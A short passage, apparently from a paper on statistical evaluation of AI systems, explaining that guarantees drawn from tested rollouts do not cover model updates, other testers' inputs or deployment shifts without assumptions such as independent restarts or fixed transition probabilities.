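None of these guarantees covers conditions that the evaluator didn't test. If the provider changes the model the day after the run, the first 1,000 rollouts don't limit what $\mu_{1001}$ can be.

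Another tester would choose different requests, and deployment adds users and tools that the test did not include. *CELEUS* leaves shifts in the input distribution to future work. Zhou and colleagues note that when an auditor has to invent the test cases, a clean result applies only to the auditor's own version of the input population.

An evaluator who wants to predict later rollouts needs an assumption that connects them to earlier ones. Independent restarts and frozen testers can make such an assumption plausible. The evaluator could also assume a fixed transition rule. Kueffner and colleagues construct confidence sequences for a system's unknown transition probabilities and use them to work out how likely the system is to ever reach a given state, but this works only while those probabilities stay the same.
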